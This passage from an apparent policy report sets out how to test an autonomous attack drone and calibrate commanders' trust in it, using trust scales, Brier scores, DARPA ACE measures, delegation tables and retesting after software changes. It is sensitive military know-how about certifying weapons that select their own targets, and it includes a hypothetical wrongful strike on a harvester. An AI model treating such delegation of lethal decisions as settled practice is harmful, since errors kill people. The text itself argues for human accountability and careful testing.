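Armies generally train and certify a dog with its handler, because a good dog and a good handler may not work well together. The same reasoning suggests that a new company commander should not inherit the previous one's training record. The new commander could move quickly through the early steps but should still complete the last three with the staff. An experienced commander should also return to the second step after a major software update, because predictions that used to be right may now be wrong.

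### Skills that fade when the drone usually succeeds

When automation works well, people lose opportunities to practise the skills it has taken over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people need those skills when the automation fails, which is often when the situation is at its worst. Anania and colleagues repeat her warning and cite a 2017 paper that found it still relevant.

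Relying on automation may weaken cognitive skills more than manual ones. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while varying the amount of automation. The pilots' ability to scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. A commander who loses contact with a drone needs similar skills to estimate where it is, decide what comes next and notice that something is wrong.

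A drone that succeeds 19 times in 20 will fail about once every 20 months if the company uses it monthly, and by then the captain may well have moved to another job. Meanwhile, the company has had little reason to send scouts to find the guns, request smoke or plan a crossing on the assumption that the enemy can still fire. A commander who has lost the skill to use these methods will also undervalue them, and may send the drone in conditions where they used to be the better choice.

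Practice without the drone has to be scheduled routinely, because units won't choose to train without a working one. Perhaps one exercise in four could start without it, and trainers could withdraw it halfway through another, after the staff have built their plan around it. The trainers should record how long the company takes to find the guns by other means. If that time keeps increasing, the fallback is becoming less effective, and the failure rate the commander calculated as tolerable last year no longer applies.

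## Measuring trust and revising the delegation

By the end of training, the company has records of what the drone did under jamming and of what the commander expected and decided. Comparing them shows whether the commander's trust is calibrated and which entries in the delegation table need to change. Researchers usually measure trust by giving people questionnaires, asking them to predict what the machine will do, or watching whether they rely on it. These three methods can produce quite different results for the same person.

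### What questionnaires miss

Jian and colleagues published the best-known trust questionnaire, the Jian scale, in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Some concern distrust, such as whether the system is deceptive, and others concern confidence and dependability. Wojton and colleagues published the nine-statement Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) in 2020. It gives separate scores for how well people think they understand the system and how well they think it performs. A commander who scores high on performance and low on understanding is probably relying on other people's judgment of the system.

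Both questionnaires take a few minutes and are useful for comparing the same staff before and after training. But neither score is a probability, so a commander's average of 5.4 out of 7 can't be compared directly with how often the drone succeeds. Because the statements are about the system as a whole, the scores don't show whether a commander trusts its navigation more than its target recognition. TOAST's understanding score is also a self-assessment, and a commander can feel sure of how the drone behaves when it loses its link and still be wrong.

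Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, argue that general trust scales fit weapons poorly because they were based mainly on data from civilians or young troops with little operational experience. Working for the US Army's armaments centre, they wrote a questionnaire in which soldiers compared AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. They collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top exercise to live firing.

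The new questionnaire also had problems. The researchers analysed answers from three of the events and found that the questions fell into four groups, one of which made little sense. Mezzacappa and colleagues concede that the questionnaire may not measure trust cleanly, partly because some questions asked about two things at once. Specialists found it hard to write a good trust survey, so a battalion staff should probably not write its own. At the live-fire event, three groups of soldiers were to use drones that differed in how well they performed, which could have shown whether trust followed performance, but the event ended because all three drones broke.

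*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) compared trust ratings with behaviour in an F-16 simulator. Twenty-eight people, half of them military pilots, directed four uncrewed aircraft against air defences. A tablet displayed how likely each radar contact was to be a real target, and the experimenters made some of those figures misleading. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout, averaging 3.8 in missions that opened with good advice and 2.4 in missions that opened with bad advice.

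The running ratings followed the quality of the advice but did not correlate significantly with how often people took it. Scores on a questionnaire after each mission correlated more strongly with how often people took the advice, at 0.48, which accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation. In the paper's discussion section, the two researchers claim that both measures were related to performance, which overstates the results for the running ratings. Both work for CAE, a simulation company that developed the running measure.

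Scielzo and Lin also found that advice early in a mission anchored trust, and later changes in its accuracy made little difference. If commanders behave the same way, they may keep trusting a drone that does well on its first two training flights long after it becomes unreliable. However, the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which missions had good advice, so somebody should repeat the experiment before trainers rely on the result.

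### Predictions and choices over 20 runs

Before each run, the commander writes down the chance that the drone will succeed, then decides whether to delegate the mission to it. The prediction expresses trust as a probability, which trainers can compare with the drone's success rate. They need both the prediction and the decision, because a commander may predict success but be unwilling to act on it, and people also rely on machines for reasons other than trust.

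Suppose the company makes 20 jammed runs with inert munitions. The commander predicts a 90 per cent chance of success for each run and delegates 18 of them. On the other two, the drone flies without permission to attack and logs what it would have done.

| | Succeeds, or would have | Fails, or would have | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Kept back | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 20 |

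The drone succeeded 13 times in 20, or 65 per cent, so the commander's prediction of 90 per cent was 25 points too high. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, because a drone with a true success rate of 90 per cent would do this badly in only about 1 in 400 such series. The size of the gap is less certain. True success rates from about 44 to 82 per cent are reasonably consistent with 13 successes in 20, so the gap could be as small as 8 points or as large as 46.

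The commander chose appropriately in 13 of the 20 runs, delegating the 12 that succeeded and keeping back one that would have failed. (The drone also had 13 successes, but this is a coincidence.) Overreliance is the share of failures that the commander delegated, here 6 of 7. Underreliance is the share of successes that the commander kept back, here 1 of 13.

A commander could have made 13 appropriate choices simply by delegating all 20 runs without looking at the weather. Suppose a second commander delegated 13 runs, of which 11 succeeded, and kept back seven, of which five would have failed. That commander would have made 16 appropriate choices with the same drone.

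Trainers can score the predictions as weather forecasters do, with the Brier score. They count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, square the difference between each prediction and its result, and take the average. Lower is better. For the commander who always predicted 90 per cent, the score is

(13 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.9²) / 20 = 0.29

Predicting 50 per cent every time would have scored better, at 0.25. If the second commander had predicted 85 per cent for the 13 delegated runs and 30 per cent for the other seven, the score would have been about 0.16. That commander's trust has what Lee and See call resolution, because it is higher for the runs the drone can handle than for the ones it can't.

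Trainers can score the runs a commander kept back only if the drone also flew them without acting. Otherwise, they would know that 12 of the 18 delegated runs succeeded, but not whether the commander was right about the two runs kept back. The number of appropriate choices could then be 12, 13 or 14, and trainers could not calculate underreliance. A more cautious commander would keep back more runs, leaving more results missing.

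Flying the drone without letting it attack has limits too. Someone must find out what was really at the place it would have attacked. And after a real strike the surviving guns would probably move, so the log is better evidence about the drone's first attack than about its third.

How much the 25-point error matters also depends on the commander's fallback. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) uses a definition of overtrust that compares the machine's reliability, the person's estimate of it, and the person's chance of success without the machine. Under this definition, people overtrust a machine when they wrongly think it is the better choice. If smoke and artillery would succeed 75 per cent of the time, the company commander will wrongly prefer the drone. At 50 per cent, the drone is still the better choice, but a commander who expects it to succeed 90 per cent of the time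 may not reserve any smoke.

### How DARPA measured pilots' trust

The most ambitious effort to measure trust during flight was Air Combat Evolution (ACE). DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began it in 2019 with AI-flown dogfights as its test case. DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution* lists measuring, calibrating, increasing and predicting trust among the programme's aims. Increasing trust can conflict with calibrating it because, as Taylor acknowledges in the slides, calibration sometimes requires a display to lower the user's trust in the system.

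The researchers used two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa, with cockpit sensors that recorded pilots' physical responses, according to DARPA (2023). The pilot managed the wider battle while a safety pilot in the other seat made the control movements that the AI called for, so that the aircraft appeared to fight by itself. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* reports that the programme's manager considered the time between disengagements (moments when the pilot takes control back from the AI) a major measure of trust. The team also tracked pilots' heads and eyes to see how often they checked on the AI.

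A University of Iowa experiment used much the same measures. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) had nine pilots do a mission-management task in live flight while monitoring an autonomous agent in a dogfight. They recorded disengagements, how often the pilots checked on the agent, and mental workload, and compared these with traditional questionnaires. The measures gave possible signs of trust during the flight, but the team left it to later work to determine whether that trust was appropriate, too high or too low. A pilot who rarely checks on the agent may be complacent or may have judged correctly that it needs no help.

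The software company SoarTech worked on the trust part of ACE (Halldale, *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, 2021). Its experimental display, which Taylor presents, included an estimate of the AI's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Pilots found it useful to have a simpler sign of whether the aircraft was attacking or defending. The chance of winning was hard to calculate, and the estimate would help only if it was reliable. A company commander could use a similar figure before launch, but would need to know which trials it came from.

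In January 2023 the programme held a trust event in simulators, and it planned calibration flights later that year in the X-62A, a modified F-16. Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that safety pilots on the X-62A could switch off the AI but never had to during its dogfights. This is good evidence about the safety of those flights but weak evidence about whether the pilots' trust was well calibrated, since a complacent pilot would not have touched the switch either. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, which ACE partly funded, found that an aid for directing pilots' attention raised their trust and task performance and reduced their workload. The improvement in performance is more persuasive than the rise in trust, because trust can rise without becoming more accurate.

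These measures don't work when the link is down, but trainers can watch for similar signs before launch, such as whether the commander asks for the latest trial results, reserves smoke or sends a scout to the ridge. A commander who gives the drone top marks on a questionnaire and then reserves all the battalion's smoke may trust it less than the marks suggest, or may just be prudent, so trainers should ask why.

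### Surveys of officers and experiments on automation bias

Studies of officers have mostly measured what they say about imaginary systems. In the Modern War Institute collection, Paul Lushenko describes a survey of nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Navy war colleges in October 2023. The officers each read nine scenarios about a new AI-enabled technology in a war with a major power and rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5. Lushenko varied details such as the technology's precision, its purpose and who supervised it.

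The officers trusted the technology more when it was precise, non-lethal and under human supervision, and when its use complied with international law. Their trust fell sharply when it carried out strikes autonomously. One officer wanted precision above 95 per cent from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable, a standard that the drone with 13 successes in 20 would be unlikely to meet. Nearly 500 officer cadets who took a similar survey a month later were more trusting, and more willing to accept mistaken identifications if the technology contributed a lot to the mission. Captains fall between the two groups in age, so a battalion commander should not assume that a captain shares his or her caution.

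The surveys produced thousands of answers, but from fewer than 600 people, and the war-college officers were a convenience sample. Respondents also didn't have to act on their answers, and an officer who distrusts autonomous strikes in a classroom may still delegate a strike to an autonomous system when the company has to cross open ground in half an hour.

Experiments on automation bias come closer to measuring reliance. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* defines the bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to complete an identification task with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly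 averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most.

The experiment raises the possibility that a short introductory course could turn a wary commander into an overconfident one. It doesn't establish this, because it compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course, but it gives trainers a reason to measure reliance both before and after the course.

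In May 2025 researchers gave a similar task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The results went against the fear that military use of AI decision aids would necessarily cause more accidents. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the study suggested training against automation bias could be effective, but that cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examined accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners, and Army and Navy air defences. They recommend changing design and procedures as well as training. This makes sense because a display that hides the drone's position error can mislead even a well-trained commander.

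### Widening, keeping, narrowing or withdrawing an entry

The drone's test record should determine what the delegation table permits, and the trust scores should determine which commanders may use those permissions and what further training they need. The model by Maathuis and Cools would be a poor guide here because it lets higher trust directly increase the AI's authority. Under that model, the drone would have gained extra freedom because the commander in the 20 runs overestimated it.

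The staff should revise the table one entry at a time, because an overall success rate of 65 per cent doesn't show which decisions went wrong. Suppose that in four of the seven failures the drone flew under low cloud and found no guns, in two it lost its position among hills and landed in the wrong place, and in one it attacked a combine harvester. The staff might then change the lost-link column like this.

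| Decision | Evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Route | No failures here, and 59 clean runs elsewhere in a corridor twice as wide | Widen the corridor |
| Search area | Nothing new | Keep |
| Identification | Four of five flights under low cloud found nothing | Narrow: no searches under low cloud |
| Engagement | One attack on a harvester | Withdraw: the drone only reports |
| Abort | The drone obeyed every limit it reached | Keep |
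| Recovery | Two wrong landings, both among hills | Narrow: land only at the site in open ground |

Widening the delegation requires evidence from the wider conditions, because twenty clean runs inside the old corridor would not show how the drone performs outside it. Narrowing the delegation makes sense when the failures share a condition that the commander can recognise before launch. Excluding the five flights under low cloud, the drone succeeded on 12 of 15, or 80 per cent. But the staff chose to exclude low cloud after seeing the results, so they need new runs to check that limit.

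A single mistake can justify withdrawing permission to attack. Suppose the permission rested on 59 earlier runs without a wrong attack, enough to show a failure rate below 5 per cent. Adding these 20 runs gives one wrong attack in 79, but with one failure the same standard requires 93 runs. The staff can't fly 14 more and stop if none includes a wrong attack, because that would be extending the test until the drone passes. They need to find out why the drone chose the harvester, and any repair will produce new software that needs its own runs.

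### When trust and performance disagree

Suppose a different drone meets its standard, but its commander delegates only four of 20 runs. All four succeed, and the logs show that 15 of the other 16 would have succeeded too. Underreliance is 15 of 19, the share of runs suited to the drone that the commander didn't delegate. On a real operation, soldiers might have taken risks that the drone could have spared them. The entry in the table should stay as it is, because it permits the commander to delegate but doesn't require it.

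The trainers should first ask why the commander held back, because the reason may be something the tests missed, such as river mist on most mornings. If the reason turns out to be mistaken, they can go through the logs of the 15 missed successes with the commander. The commander could then start by delegating tasks where mistakes are easy to reverse, such as photographing vehicles. Ordering a commander to trust the drone would change the reliance figure but not the commander's judgement of the drone.

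Distrust is hard to assess from outside. Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that a US warship captain delayed installing an AI-based software update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis in Yemen because of uncertainty about using the AI in combat. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, blames a lack of doctrine and training. That may be right, but a mid-campaign update also gives a crew no time to learn what has changed. Without the update's test record, nobody can tell whether the captain was too cautious.

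When commanders trust a poor drone, headquarters should first withdraw or narrow the permission to use it, on the day it learns of the problem, and then retrain the commanders. Retraining may take weeks, and a commander could send the drone out tomorrow. Headquarters should also warn every other unit whose drones run the same software version, even if those drones have not yet failed.

### When earlier evidence expires

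A test record describes one version of the drone in particular conditions. The table lists changes that should prompt a review and the smallest retest that seems sensible for each.

| Change | What it puts in doubt | Partial retest |
|---|---|---|
| New recognition software | Identification and engagement | Recorded video, then fresh live runs before any permission to attack |
| New autopilot rules | Link-loss behaviour, abort and recovery | Simulation and signal injection, then a few live flights |
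| New camera or aerial | Every function that uses its output; perhaps flight time | Bench or chamber tests, then flights on the old routes |
| New enemy jammer | Control link, navigation and timing | Injection of the new signal, then live jamming |
| New terrain | Identification, camera navigation and radio coverage | Flights without jamming, then a jammed sample |
| New commander | The trust scores, but not the drone's record | The later training steps, with the new commander's staff |

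Partial retesting assumes that a change affects only some functions, which is not always true. A larger recognition program may take processing time from the navigation software and make the drone slower to notice a false position. After any change, engineers should therefore run a short standard set of test cases covering all the drone's functions and every failure found so far. Even a long-established system can regress. Steckler reports that THAAD, an American missile defence system first fielded in 2008, failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020.

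Recorded flights make retesting cheaper because engineers can play old video to new software and compare its output with the old software's. But the recording shows only what the camera saw on the old route. If the new software would have turned left off that route at the first barn, the rest of the video does not show what the drone would have encountered.

Frequent software updates can make it impossible to maintain a drone's permission to attack. If collecting 59 jammed runs takes three quarterly events and the maker changes the recognition software every month, the evidence will always be about an old version. The unit can keep the version it has tested and miss some improvements, or install the updates and use the drone only for reconnaissance.

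### Signatures and records

The decision needs several signatures because no one person knows enough to vouch for all of it. A tester who does not answer to the maker or the company commander should sign the test record. The operator should confirm that the drone on the launch pad has the software version in that record. Battalion should sign for any authority it passes down, and the company commander should sign for the mission's limits. These signatures do not replace the senior approvals that Directive 3000.09 requires for an autonomous weapon.

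The commander's signature matters most because the commander remains accountable, as in the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues cite. The commander is responsible for deciding that the tester's numbers were good enough for this mission, although the tester is responsible for their accuracy.

The record should let someone who wasn't involved reconstruct the decision a year later. It should include the software version, the jamming, the limits, the commander's predictions and choices, the drone's log, and the reason for each change to the table. It should also include the names of anyone who objected and their reasons. The unit should keep one copy, since the captain will probably have moved on, and another should go with the drone if a different unit takes it over. An investigator could then tell whether a mistaken attack came from an unknown fault or an ignored warning.

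### Pressure to field

People who want the drone in service will put pressure on all of these judgements. Steckler says the Pentagon has orders to become an "AI-first" force, and gives examples of the harm haste can do. The Pentagon fielded Switchblade attack drones relatively quickly under its Replicator programme, but limited early testing left them unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine, and they underperformed. In Vietnam, marines received the M-16 rifle in a rushed introduction, and it was highly prone to failure.

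Steckler acknowledges that delay can also get people killed. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks. One soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That policy is reasonable for a cheap piloted drone, because a failure usually means losing only the drone. It works less well for a drone that chooses its own targets, because the unit may stop using it only after it has attacked the wrong people.

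The distortion rarely requires anyone to lie. A staff under a deadline can discard a failed run because the wind was unusual but keep a success from the same afternoon. It can describe the attack on the harvester as a partial success because the drone found a vehicle. It can also renew last year's permission because nobody has time to review it. Commanders will also learn to give high trust scores if headquarters makes such scores a goal.

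The staff can resist some of this by agreeing in advance what counts as a failure and by writing down the reason for excluding any run before anyone knows its result. Headquarters should keep trust scores out of officers' performance reports. Each permission in the lost-link column should also expire on a set date, after which the entry returns to "nobody" unless the tester and the commander both sign again.
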